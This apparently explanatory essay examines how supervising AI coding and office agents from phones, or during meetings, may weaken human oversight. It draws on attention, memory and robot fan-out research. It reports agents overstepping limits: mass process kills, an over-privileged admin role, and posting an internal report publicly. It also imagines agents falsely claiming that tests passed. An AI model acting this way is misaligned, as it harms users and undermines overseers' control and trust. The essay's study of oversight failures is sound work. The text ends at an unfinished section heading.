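# Does supervising AI agents while doing other things make oversight worse?

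## What it means to supervise an agent while doing something else

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It may edit files, run programs, send messages and change settings for hours. The overseer is the person who remains responsible for noticing and correcting its errors. Until 2026 the overseer mostly had to sit at the computer where the agent ran. Now the agent can send questions to the overseer's phone, and the overseer can answer them while doing something else.

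For example, a developer might ask an agent to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a codebase where people keep unfinished work) and then go into a meeting. While a colleague is asking her a question, her phone shows a request to allow or deny a command that would delete every branch whose name fits a certain pattern. She skims the command, remembers asking for something like it, and taps Allow. She doesn't notice that the branches are on the shared server rather than her laptop, or that some of them belong to other people.

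The meeting is invented, but the deletion is based on a real incident. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adapts it from an internal incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

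### Four review tasks

The developer was answering a permission prompt, a request by the agent to approve one action before carrying it out. The prompt appears when the agent reaches that step, whatever the overseer is doing at the time. The overseer sees that one action and answers yes or no.

An overseer watching a live run follows the trace, the record of the agent's steps and stated reasons, as it grows. *Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's product page for its office-work agent, describes a display of the files the agent opens, the tools it uses and the choices it makes. Such a display doesn't require a response, so the overseer has to notice problems without being prompted.

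Plan approval happens before the agent starts. The overseer reads what the agent intends to do and accepts it, changes it or sends it back, while a mistake still takes almost no effort to fix. The overseer can also check the work after the agent has finished. In software, this usually means opening a pull request, a package of proposed changes, and reading the diff, which lists what changed line by line. The overseer also looks at the test results and the agent's summary, then merges the changes into the shared code or refuses them.

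People respond to these tasks very differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. A plan contains more to disagree with than a routine command does, and a user may reject one after changing their mind about what they want, so these rates alone don't show that users read plans carefully and prompts carelessly. But the gap is wide enough that a finding about one kind of review should not be treated as a finding about oversight in general.

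### Four causes that the meeting mixes together

If the developer approves a bad command in that meeting, at least four things could be to blame.

She was dividing her attention between listening and reading, so neither got all of it. She was also switching tasks. She had left the agent's work ten minutes earlier and had to recall what she had asked for and how far the agent had got. She was reading on a small screen. This may also have been her fortieth Allow button of the day, in which case she was responding to it less strongly because she had seen the prompt so many times, an effect called habituation.

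Any of these can occur without the others. A developer with a large monitor and nothing else to do can still approve the ninetieth prompt without reading it. Someone giving a phone their whole attention can still struggle to follow a long diff on it. A person who closes their email before turning to the agent has switched tasks but is not dividing their attention. Someone who follows a call and a scrolling trace at the same time is dividing their attention, even on a large screen.

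A study of one cause is not evidence about the others. An experiment in which people read quietly on phones can measure the effect of the screen, but not the effect of being in a meeting. A laboratory study of interruptions on a desktop computer doesn't measure the effect of using a phone. In logs of real approvals, all four causes may be present, and we can't tell from the log which one produced a given tap. It also isn't safe to add up effects measured separately, because a small screen might matter little to a rested reader and a lot to someone listening to a colleague. The remedies differ too, since a larger display will not fix habituation.

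The phrase "small screen" covers two problems. One is legibility, meaning how much text fits and how easy it is to read. The other is whether the overseer receives the necessary information, which can go wrong on any display. Codeep's *v3.0.0* (2026), the release notes of a small coding agent, describes a fixed bug in which the approval request named only the program, `git`, when the full command was `git status`. The terminal and the phone received the same truncated text. Even an attentive overseer could not have judged the request, because `git` can display a harmless status report or destroy work depending on the words that follow it.

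### Six kinds of error

The knowledge an overseer needs in order to object depends on the kind of error. Three recent incidents inside Anthropic illustrate the first three kinds below. An automatic check stopped each one before it caused any harm. The examples for the remaining kinds are invented.

- Obviously destructive actions are ones that a stranger to the project would question on reading them. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
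- Actions outside the agreed scope can look reasonable until the overseer compares them with the request. Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude reached for a cloud role with full administrative control.
- Actions harmful only in context depend on facts that the command may not show. Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to post the document on a public code-sharing site instead. Sharing the report was the task, and the harm lay in who would be able to read it.
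- Silent defects are errors in finished work that no failed test or warning reveals, such as an invoicing routine that rounds in the wrong direction. Their opposite is a visible failure, which announces itself.
- False statements in the agent's summary mislead an overseer who relies on it. The agent may write that all tests passed when it ran only half of them.
- Things the agent failed to do leave nothing on the screen to object to. An agent that should have updated forty pages and updated thirty-eight produces a diff in which every line is correct.

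The branch deletion belongs to the second kind and perhaps also the third, so the borders are not sharp.

Anthropic's engineers instead sort dangerous actions by why the agent took them: excess initiative, an honest mistake about what an action would affect, hostile instructions planted in something the agent read, or a goal of the agent's own. The reason matters a great deal for building agents, but less to someone supervising from a phone, because the command can look the same in every case.

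A permission prompt can expose the first three kinds of error but is unlikely to expose the rest. An overseer can catch an omission in advance by noticing that the plan is missing a step. Silent defects and false summaries can usually be caught only by checking the finished work, though someone watching the run might see a test fail that the summary later leaves out.

### Misses, false alarms and the 97% figure

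An overseer can err by accepting something wrong (a miss) or rejecting something right (a false alarm). Engineers who build automatic checks track these errors as the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.

An overseer may miss more bad actions because their sensitivity has fallen, meaning they are worse at telling bad actions from good ones. Or their criterion may have risen, meaning they need more suspicion before objecting. Psychologists separate these explanations with a method called signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity independently of readiness to object.

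Suppose that at her desk, the developer stops 80% of bad commands and wrongly stops 20% of good ones. In meetings, she stops only 50% of the bad ones and just under 5% of the good ones. Her misses have risen from 20% to 50%, but her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell bad commands from good ones, has not changed. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is z(share of bad items stopped) minus z(share of good items stopped), where z turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve. It is about 1.7 in both settings. Her criterion has shifted, so she lets more of both kinds of command through. If she had stopped 50% of the bad commands and still 20% of the good ones, d′ would have fallen by half, to about 0.84, because she would have become worse at telling them apart. A reminder of what is at stake might correct a shifted criterion, but it is unlikely to do much for someone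 who lacks the time or information to judge.

Any study that counts only misses therefore cannot show what caused them. Approval rates have the same limitation, and they also depend on prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are actually wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are bad, and an overseer approves 97% of the 1,000 and rejects the other 30. Those 30 could include all ten bad prompts or none of them, and the approval rate would be the same.

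Real approval rates are close to this imaginary one. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that over one week, Amazon's coding agent Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. Anthropic takes its own 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Reflexive approval is a plausible explanation, but the rate alone can't establish it. Testing it would require prompts whose right answer is known beforehand.

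### What a phone lets the overseer approve

Supervision by phone became an ordinary product feature within about five months. Anthropic released remote control for Claude Code on February 24 (Willison, 2026, *Claude Code Remote Control*). OpenAI added its coding agent, Codex, to the ChatGPT phone app as a preview on May 14 (*Work with Codex from anywhere*, 2026). GitHub made remote control for Copilot CLI sessions generally available on May 18 (*Remote control for Copilot CLI sessions now generally available*, 2026), and the code editor Cursor released an iPhone app at the end of June. Anthropic extended phone control to Claude Cowork on July 7 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Now you can direct Anthropic's Claude Cowork AI from your phone*). This considerably widened the group of overseers, since more than 90% of Cowork's use is for things other than software development, with business operations and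 content creation the largest categories, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*.

An overseer can now do all four review tasks on a phone. GitHub's documentation covers three of them: following a session's output live, approving or denying permission requests, and approving or rejecting plans. The overseer can also redirect the agent or cancel its work. For finished work, GitHub's launch post describes creating and reviewing a pull request on the phone, ending with "Merge and move on." Codex sends screenshots, terminal output, diffs and test results to the phone. Cursor's documentation says the overseer can use its app to merge a pull request or turn on auto-merge, and can track up to eight agents from the lock screen.

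Companies that make AI agents expect people to supervise them while busy with something else. GitHub suggests glancing at an agent's session "while you work on something else". OpenAI describes a commuter on a train choosing between two ways of restructuring some code, which amounts to approving a plan. *Build from anywhere with Cursor for iOS* (Brauchli, Mukherjee and Niparko) suggests starting agents while cooking or between sets at the gym, and Anthropic describes a user redirecting a draft during a meeting. Since the companies advertise this use, it would be odd to treat divided attention as misuse.

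The same companies concede that the phone gives a partial view. Cursor's app has no editor, terminal or file browser, and the overseer sees changed files as a diff without the surrounding workspace. The iPad version has room to show a review next to the conversation and diffs at full width. Anthropic calls the desktop "the place for deep work". It also promises that nothing ships until the user has reviewed and approved it, but the user can do all of the approving on a phone.

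Prompts have since moved to even smaller screens. Sesh's *Remote control for every coding agent* advertises an app that works with several companies' agents and puts Allow and Don't Allow buttons on a locked phone. *Claude is now on Apple Watch* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Anthropic released a watch app in early December. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Apple Watch* explains that when a card appears, the user taps "Show details" to see the request and then picks "Allow once", "Always allow" or "Decline". For connected tools, Claude may also ask aloud in English, and the user can answer by saying yes. Choosing "Always allow" for such a tool applies everywhere the person uses Claude, so a tap on the watch can also remove a prompt from the desktop. GitHub is stricter for now, because the command that allows everything does not work from its remote interface.

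### Fewer prompts, and different ones

While permission prompts were spreading to new devices, agent makers were also working to remove most of them. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant nobody could start a large task and walk away. Some users turned the prompts off. Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is a second AI model that screens each proposed action.

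Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's version and give an illustrative count from the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where Codex may work without asking. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In general, Codex in this mode stops for a person about 200 times less often. Some requests still bypass the reviewer and go straight to the person, such as permission for each application Codex operates on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

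Other companies have followed. Anthropic made automatic screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, after tests in which the check caught more dangerous commands than people did. In October it announced the same default for most of its apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. GitHub's version, which became generally available on October 26, lets clearly safe requests proceed and requires a person's approval for all others (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*). Kiro's version, from November, approves routine actions, blocks those it classes as unsafe and asks the user about the uncertain ones.

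Having a model review prompts first changes which prompts reach a person, as well as how many. In OpenAI's illustration, if the reviewer's seven denials were correct, about 1% of the old prompts should have been denied. The three prompts that still reach a person each follow a denial, so the share that should be denied is probably much higher among them. With Kiro and Copilot, the remaining prompts are by design the ones a model could not clear. Overseers will probably habituate less when prompts are rare, but they will have been away from the agent's work for longer when one arrives, and the question will be harder.

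No one sees a prompt for the 713 approved actions. If some of them were wrong, a person can find out only by watching the run or checking what it produced. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. For other work, practice is moving towards the arrangement at Nuro, a company that runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished pull requests ready for review by morning.

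## What theories of attention and memory predict

The developer in the meeting had to read a prompt while a colleague was talking, decide whether to allow the command, and remember what she had asked the agent to do. Psychologists have separate theories about each of these difficulties. They tested these theories mostly with tones, letters and puzzles, long before anyone supervised an AI agent. The theories still lead to fairly specific predictions about which reviews will get worse, though some of those predictions conflict.

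### Choosing one response at a time

*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews experiments in which people do two very quick tasks at almost the same time, such as pressing a button in response to a tone and, a moment later, responding to something on a screen. The closer together the two signals come, the longer the second response takes. When they nearly coincide, showing the second signal 50 milliseconds earlier doesn't make the response to it come any sooner.

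Pashler explains this by dividing each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and producing it. Perceiving, and usually producing, can overlap with another task, but people can choose only one response at a time, which creates a bottleneck. He compares this to a bank with one teller. A customer who takes longer at the window delays the next customer by the same amount. But the next customer can fill in a deposit slip slowly while waiting and leave no later, because they would have been standing in line anyway.

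The analogy yields testable predictions. Making the second signal fainter, and so slower to perceive, should delay the second response less when the tasks overlap, and it does. Making the second response harder to choose should slow that response by the same amount however close together the signals are. In one experiment, a scrambled match between shapes and keys slowed it by about 60 milliseconds at every interval between the signals. Making the first response take longer to carry out should hardly delay the second task. Three keypresses took 489 milliseconds longer than one but delayed the second task by only 64 milliseconds.

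Retrieving something from memory also has to wait while a person chooses a response to another task, and so do some comparisons, such as judging which of two similar boxes is wider. Simple visual search can happen at the same time. People searched for a green T among green Os and red Ts almost as accurately while choosing a response to a tone as they did afterwards.

In the meeting, the developer could notice the word "delete" on her phone while following the conversation. Comparing the command with what she had asked for requires memory, so she would have to wait for a gap in her thinking about the meeting to do it. The theory predicts that she would answer later, but not necessarily less well. The danger is that she taps Allow before making the comparison.

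Watching a live run could be easier to combine with other things, depending on what the overseer is watching for. Pashler suggests that drivers can think about something else while watching for pedestrians because the watching doesn't need the bottleneck, as long as spotting a pedestrian can quickly interrupt the thought. Waiting for a red error message is much like this. Noticing that the agent's stated reason doesn't follow from what it found is different, because it takes comparison and memory.

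Reading a plan or a diff consists largely of such steps. An overseer can still do it during a meeting by alternating between the two, which over an hour will look like sharing attention. Pashler compares this to a plumber who works at Jane's house in the morning and John's in the afternoon, where it would be misleading to say that Jane and John shared a plumber all day.

Practice makes each step faster, but Pashler found no evidence that it removes the bottleneck. *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997) disputes that the bottleneck exists. Its models, known as EPIC, reproduce the same delays while assuming that people can apply the rules for two tasks at once. If EPIC is right, some of the waiting reflects how people schedule their work, which overseers might improve with practice. Either way, the measured delays last a fraction of a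 second, so they can't on their own explain why someone approves a bad command that would have stayed on the screen for ten minutes.

### Tasks that compete for the same resources

Multiple resource theory tries to explain why some pairs of tasks are much easier to combine than others. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens divides mental resources in four ways. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from selecting and carrying out actions. Spatial tasks use different resources from verbal ones, and hearing from seeing. Within vision, the focal vision people use to read draws on different resources from the ambient vision they use to stay upright and move in the right direction. The theory predicts that two tasks interfere more when they share more of these resources.

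Wickens turns this into a score from 0 to 8 for a pair of tasks. Each task gets 0 points for demand if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets 1 more point for each division on which the tasks overlap, up to 4. Scoring an overseer's day this way takes some judgement, but the results would be roughly as follows.

| Other activity | Review | Demand | Overlap | Total |
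|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking a familiar route | Reading a diff | 0 + 2 | 1 (seeing) | 3 |
| Following a discussion | Reading a short prompt | 2 + 1 | 2 (thinking, verbal) | 5 |
| Following a discussion | Hearing the same prompt | 2 + 1 | 3 (thinking, verbal, hearing) | 6 |
| Following a discussion | Reading a diff | 2 + 2 | 2 (thinking, verbal) | 6 |
| Writing a careful email | Reading a diff | 2 + 2 | 4 (all) | 8 |

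Approving a long plan or following a trace closely would score about the same as reading a diff. The spoken prompts on Anthropic's watch app would work poorly in a meeting and better on a walk, when people need their eyes but can still listen.

The model did well in a driving simulator, where people drove on three kinds of road while doing extra tasks delivered in three ways. Across the nine combinations, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well drivers responded to hazards and 92% of the variation in how well they did the extra task. But nine averages are not many to fit, and the model failed to predict how well drivers kept to their lane. Wickens attributes this failure to that version of the model leaving out ambient vision and to drivers prioritizing steering over everything else.

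The score estimates how much two tasks will interfere, but not which one will suffer. That depends on which task the person chooses to protect. The developer will probably protect the conversation, since her colleague will notice if she stops listening, while reading a prompt badly has no immediate consequence. Wickens also warns that the model can only rank situations. It can predict that reading a diff while writing an email is worse than reading it on a walk, but not whether either review is good enough.

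### Remembering what the agent was supposed to do

Both theories concern tasks done at the same time. But the developer had also left the agent's work ten minutes earlier, and whether the agent should touch the shared server depended on a request she no longer had in front of her.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that people have no special store for unfinished intentions. A goal is an ordinary memory, and it fades and competes with others in the ordinary way. At any moment the most active goal directs what a person does. Its activation is

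m = ln(n / √T),

where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since they formed it.

Suppose the developer concentrates on her request for two seconds. Altmann and Trafton assume that a person can call up a goal about ten times a second, so n is 20 and, with T in seconds, m is about 2.6. If she then stops thinking about the request, its activation falls to zero after 400 seconds, because √400 is also 20. Zero is the model's default threshold for retrieving a goal, so after ten minutes the activation is below the threshold. Altmann and Trafton fitted the model to a puzzle in which a new goal arose about every seven seconds, so the 400 seconds is not a literal estimate for office work. The square root is more informative because it implies that twice as much rehearsal keeps a goal available for four times as long.

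A goal in memory fades, and it also competes with other recent goals. Each of these adds to what Altmann and Trafton call the interference level, the activation of the strongest competitor. Someone who has since set two more agents to work has three requests in memory, perhaps about similar code. To recall the right one, she needs a cue that she had in mind together with the goal before she left the task, and that doesn't point equally well to the other goals. A notification that reads "Claude needs your permission" fails the second condition if all her agents send it. On a phone, she may also lack cues that meet the first condition, such as the windows and file names she was looking at on her desktop.

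The time to form such links is before the interruption takes hold. Altmann and Trafton use the term "interruption lag" for the gap between an alert and the interruption. While a phone is ringing, for example, a person can still note where they were. An overseer who chooses when to leave the agent can give herself plenty of time to do this. When the prompt later pulls her out of the meeting, she may have almost no time to note her place in it, so the meeting may suffer too.

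This affects the four review tasks differently. Plan approval should suffer least, because it usually comes soon after the request and reading the plan reminds the overseer of the goal. Watching the run keeps the goal fresh in her memory. A permission prompt may come long after she last thought about the task, with only a command to remind her of it. A finished diff arrives even later, and although it contains many reminders of what the agent changed, it contains none of what the agent forgot to do.

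The theory also explains why people sometimes complete the main task and forget the step that follows, such as taking the originals out of the copier. An overseer who has just merged a pull request may likewise forget to withdraw the extra access she gave the agent. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the theory to intentions to act later, which would include a plan to check on the agent after lunch.

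Hodgetts and Jones tested the theory with a similar puzzle and found that people took longer to retrieve a goal after longer interruptions. More complex interruptions also slowed them, which suggests that demanding activity impairs retrieval beyond the effect of elapsed time. The participants were returning to a puzzle they had been solving themselves. An overseer may have a weaker memory of the task because the agent did the intervening work without her seeing it.

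### Where the predictions conflict

Bottleneck theory predicts that the developer will judge the command better if she waits until the meeting ends to answer the prompt, because the meeting will no longer compete for the attention she needs to compare the command with her original request. But the memory equation predicts that the request will become harder to recall with every minute she waits. Including the request in the prompt largely removes this conflict, because she can read it instead of having to remember it.

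The theories also differ about spoken prompts. In Wickens's scheme, showing a prompt instead of speaking it reduces interference during a conversation. Pashler found no clear evidence that the delay in choosing a response is greater when both signals use the same sense. Wickens treats the bottleneck as a special case of his theory, in which the resources for choosing a response are very scarce. On that view, which seems reasonable, a visual prompt makes it easier to take in both the command and the conversation but doesn't remove the delay in making the decision.

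Pashler and Wickens disagree most clearly about whether an overseer can watch a run while thinking about something else. Pashler's evidence suggests that people can watch for a simple signal while thinking. Wickens holds that perceiving and thinking draw on the same pool of mental resources, so they should interfere with each other even then. Both theories predict interference when the overseer has to understand the trace.

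### Missing more without judging worse

None of these theories settles whether distraction makes an overseer worse at recognising bad commands or only less willing to object. Anna, the first of three invented overseers, is focused and stops 80% of bad commands and 5% of good ones. Her sensitivity, d′, is z(0.80) − z(0.05), or 0.84 + 1.64, which is 2.49 when calculated from unrounded values. Her criterion, c, is −[z(0.80) + z(0.05)]/2, or 0.40.

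| Overseer | Bad commands stopped | Good commands stopped | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, focused | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Ben, distracted | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Carla, distracted | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 1.04 |

Ben and Carla both miss far more bad commands than Anna does. But Carla can still tell good commands from bad ones as well as Anna can, and has only become more reluctant to object. If a reminder of the stakes brought her criterion back to 0.40, she would stop 81% of bad commands while still stopping fewer than 5% of good ones.

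The same reminder would help Ben much less. His criterion has risen too, but to stop 80% of bad commands at his present sensitivity, he would have to stop 21% of the good ones. He would find that maddening and soon go back to approving. Ben needs whatever would help him tell good commands from bad, which could be a quiet minute, the full command or the wording of his original request.

If 10 in every 1,000 commands were bad, Anna would approve about 94% of all commands, Ben 95% and Carla 98%, so judging by approval rates would identify the wrong person.

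Memory for goals predicts Ben's problem with commands that exceed the agreed scope, because an overseer who has forgotten the scope can't recognise them. It predicts less trouble with obviously destructive commands, which an overseer can recognise without remembering the scope. A developer who doesn't want to interrupt her colleague to investigate would be more like Carla.

### When a glance comes too late

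Some overseers check on an agent from time to time instead of waiting for a prompt. Suppose an overseer checks every ten minutes, and the agent makes an error that can be undone only within two minutes. If the error is equally likely to happen at any moment, she has a 2/10, or 20%, chance of checking in time to undo it.

The overseer can't catch the remaining 80% in time, however alert she is. If distraction makes her recognise only half the errors she sees, she catches 10% in time, compared with 20% if she were perfectly alert. But if she had ten minutes to undo each error, perhaps because the system holds outgoing emails or keeps deleted files for a while, she would catch 50% even while distracted. Under these assumptions, making errors reversible for longer helps much more than making her pay attention.

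She could instead look every two minutes, but thirty checks an hour would leave little time for any other task. If she keeps to her original schedule and needs one minute to work out what she is looking at, she has to check within a minute of the error. Her chance of catching it in time then falls to 10%, even if she always recognizes it.

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* describes a weakness in a security system that shows a guard each camera in turn for an equal time. A fast intruder can get past a camera while the guard is viewing another. The system could instead show the camera with the most movement, but in a storm the guard would mostly see waving trees. Similarly, an overseer who relies on an automatic ranking of agents may miss the ones that need attention if the ranking uses a poor signal.

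Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, expect agents to leave people less time to intervene. When agents delegate work to one another, activity speeds up and the consequences of a failure arrive sooner. In the example, this would shrink the two-minute window. If nobody can undo an action, such as publishing a private document, there is no window, and periodic checks, however frequent, will not help. Someone has to rule the action out in the plan, or the agent has to wait for permission before taking it, which lets the overseer finish her conversation first.

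### How many agents one person can serve

Researchers who study robots worked out the arithmetic of dividing one person among several machines more than twenty years ago. Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots that a person can operate effectively at once the fan-out. They calculate it from neglect tolerance (NT), the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time it takes to deal with the robot:

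fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE.

If an agent can run unattended for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of review, one person can serve (2 + 8)/2 = 5 agents. If each review also begins with a minute spent remembering what the agent was doing, the number falls to (3 + 8)/3, or about 3.7, so the person can fully serve only three. Olsen and Goodrich call this reorientation "context acquisition" and suspect that it is the main limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, however capable the robots become.

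Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a slightly different formula, dividing the time a robot is active by the time the person spends interacting with it. The two formulas give the same answer if the machine keeps working while the person deals with it, but an agent that has stopped for permission is not working. In the example, the agent is active for eight minutes of every ten, so the second formula gives 8/2 = 4. The person is still serving five agents, but on average only four are working at any moment.

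A person at full fan-out has no time left for anything else. Five agents that each need two minutes of attention every ten minutes take up all of the person's time, and if a meeting takes half of it, the person can manage only two. Cursor's phone app can track eight agents. One person could supervise all eight with two-minute reviews only if each agent could run safely on its own for 14 minutes between reviews, or for 21 minutes if each review took three.

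*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses neglect tolerance to estimate how much time a robot leaves its operator for other tasks, whether or not those tasks involve more robots. The idea is therefore also useful for the developer in the meeting, but her agent's neglect tolerance is hard to know. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be moving quickly toward its target while driving into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent can appear to make progress for an hour while building on a mistaken assumption.

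### What happened when people controlled several robots

Olsen and Wood tested their formula on people searching simulated mazes with up to 18 robots each. They ran the main trials as races between eight people, with cash prizes, after some earlier participants had made little effort. When robots stopped at the first obstacle, as the simplest ones did, people kept an average of 1.5 moving. The average rose to 2.9 with robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.1 with robots that could plan a short way ahead. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.1 of the planning robots moving. How many machines a person can supervise therefore depends heavily on the machines and the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, a 2014 study of large swarms, found tasks where adding robots never stopped helping.

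The formula got weaker support than these figures suggest. Olsen and Wood divided the average activity time by the fan-out and got about 3 for each kind of robot, as they expected, since the controls were always the same. But the number of robots moving at any time equals the rate at which people give commands multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot going, so this division only gives the average time between commands. The experiment therefore shows that people gave commands at a similar pace whichever robots they had. This still suggests that a person's own speed is the fixed part of the system.

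In another race, Olsen and Wood cut the display to a quarter of its pixels, so people had to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose by 25–46%, and the number of planning robots that people kept moving fell from 5.1 to 4.0. People still used desktop screens, but part of the effect came from being unable to see the whole task at once, which is also a limitation of phones.

Measuring neglect tolerance without a person involved gave figures that were much too high, because people redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, and set short goals when they didn't trust the robots with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. In that study, both commonly used fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The further the operator's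 estimate was from the robot's real ability, the more fan-out fell short of its upper limit. Overseers waste time on needless checks if they trust an agent too little, and return too late to prevent damage if they trust it too much.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) examines how waiting also limits the number of drones one person can supervise. A drone may wait while the operator deals with it, wait in a queue while the operator deals with another, or wait because the operator has lost situation awareness (an up-to-date grasp of what is going on) and hasn't noticed that it needs anything. The third kind of delay persisted even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only had to step in for exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell found that it cut the number of drones one person could control by 36%, compared with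 a model that left out waiting.

Of the robot results, this one probably applies best to current AI agents, because automatic screening also leaves people to handle the exceptions. A 36% reduction would take the five agents in the example down to about three, but it would not reflect all of the harm. Like a drone, an agent may run into trouble if it waits too long, but it may also finish on time with an unnoticed defect, which none of these measures would count.

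Outside the laboratory, operators in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) directed small robot teams in 16 search-and-rescue missions. One operator thought four robots would be the limit for a half-hour mission. Another found three robots harder to manage than before because the course was harder. Some relied on the human safety operators nearby, and one said, "I can offload that worry to them." An overseer who knows that a second AI model screens every command may reason the same way. That is sensible for the errors the model catches, but nobody may be looking for the ones it misses.

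*Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, combined an experiment on teams of operators with a simulation, and the simulation suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. One reason to expect this, according to Wickens, is that people draw on spare capacity when something unexpected happens. An overseer whose ten minutes are filled by reviewing five agents for two minutes each has no spare capacity, so when one agent needs a third minute, another has to wait.

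## Laboratory studies of watching automation during a second task

The robot studies measured how many machines a person could keep working, not whether a busy person notices when a machine that appears to be working has stopped doing its job properly. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1990s, mostly with simulated cockpits in which people fly by hand while a computer handles another task.

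### An engine monitor that sometimes failed

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC. They manually steered to keep a marker on a target and managed the fuel, while a program monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The program missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

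Each person flew four 30-minute sessions. The program's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant program were much worse than the others at catching malfunctions it missed. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to complacency, which means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants and therefore missing failures.

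In a US Navy collection, *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), Parasuraman's group reported that people who had other tasks to do caught only about 32% of the malfunctions that the monitoring program missed. When they monitored the gauges themselves, without the program, they caught more than 75%. When watching the program was their only task, they caught nearly all of its failures, whether or not its reliability was constant.

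| Who watched the gauges | Steering and fuel tasks as well? | Malfunctions the person caught |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Yes | Over 75% |
| The program, with the person as backup | No | Nearly all |
| The program, with the person as backup | Yes | About 32% |

The near-perfect result in the middle row shows that people saw the malfunctions easily and kept watching the automation when they had nothing else to do. This makes the experiment informative about divided attention, because it rules out the explanations that the malfunctions were hard to see or that people stop watching anything a computer is handling.

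In the top row, people with three tasks watched the gauges fairly well when no program was doing it for them, which rules out the simpler explanation that they were just too busy. Detection fell to a third only when people had both a second task and a program that seemed to be handling the gauges. Multiple resource theory would not by itself predict this, since watching by hand should be at least as demanding as watching a program do it.

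Tiredness doesn't explain the result well either, because people whose program varied in reliability spent just as long at the task and did much better. The number of malfunctions the program missed also doesn't explain it well, because the program that alternated between low and high reliability missed more than the one with constant high reliability and fewer than the one with constant low reliability.

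Pilots did better than non-pilots when a program took over the gauges, but they too caught fewer malfunctions than they did by hand. In a comparison of 8 pilots with 12 non-pilots, also in Morrison's collection, the pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% when backing up the program.

### Moving the gauges to the middle

In these experiments, the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen, and the manual tasks were in the centre. Perhaps people missed malfunctions simply because they seldom had a reason to look there.

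Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, therefore put the gauges in the centre. Twelve people who were not pilots did the same three tasks over two days. For six of them, the program caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout. For the other six, it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. People still monitored the constant program poorly and the variable one well. Putting the gauges in the centre didn't eliminate the problem, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it had only six people per group and no group with the gauges at the edge.

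*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* also found no benefit from rearranging the screen. Eleven pilots steered, monitored systems and acquired targets. When a computer took over the targets, their display moved closer to the systems monitor, farther away, or to a neutral position. The expected advantage of putting these two similar displays together didn't appear. The automation did help pilots steer more accurately and respond faster to the systems monitor, a benefit that would not show up in studies that count only overlooked failures.

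Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, conclude from the display studies that complacency depends on where people direct their attention, and that having the right information in view isn't enough to prevent it. If the developer in the meeting propped up a phone showing the agent's trace beside her notes, she could check it more easily but would have no more reason to do so.

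### Failures that come only once

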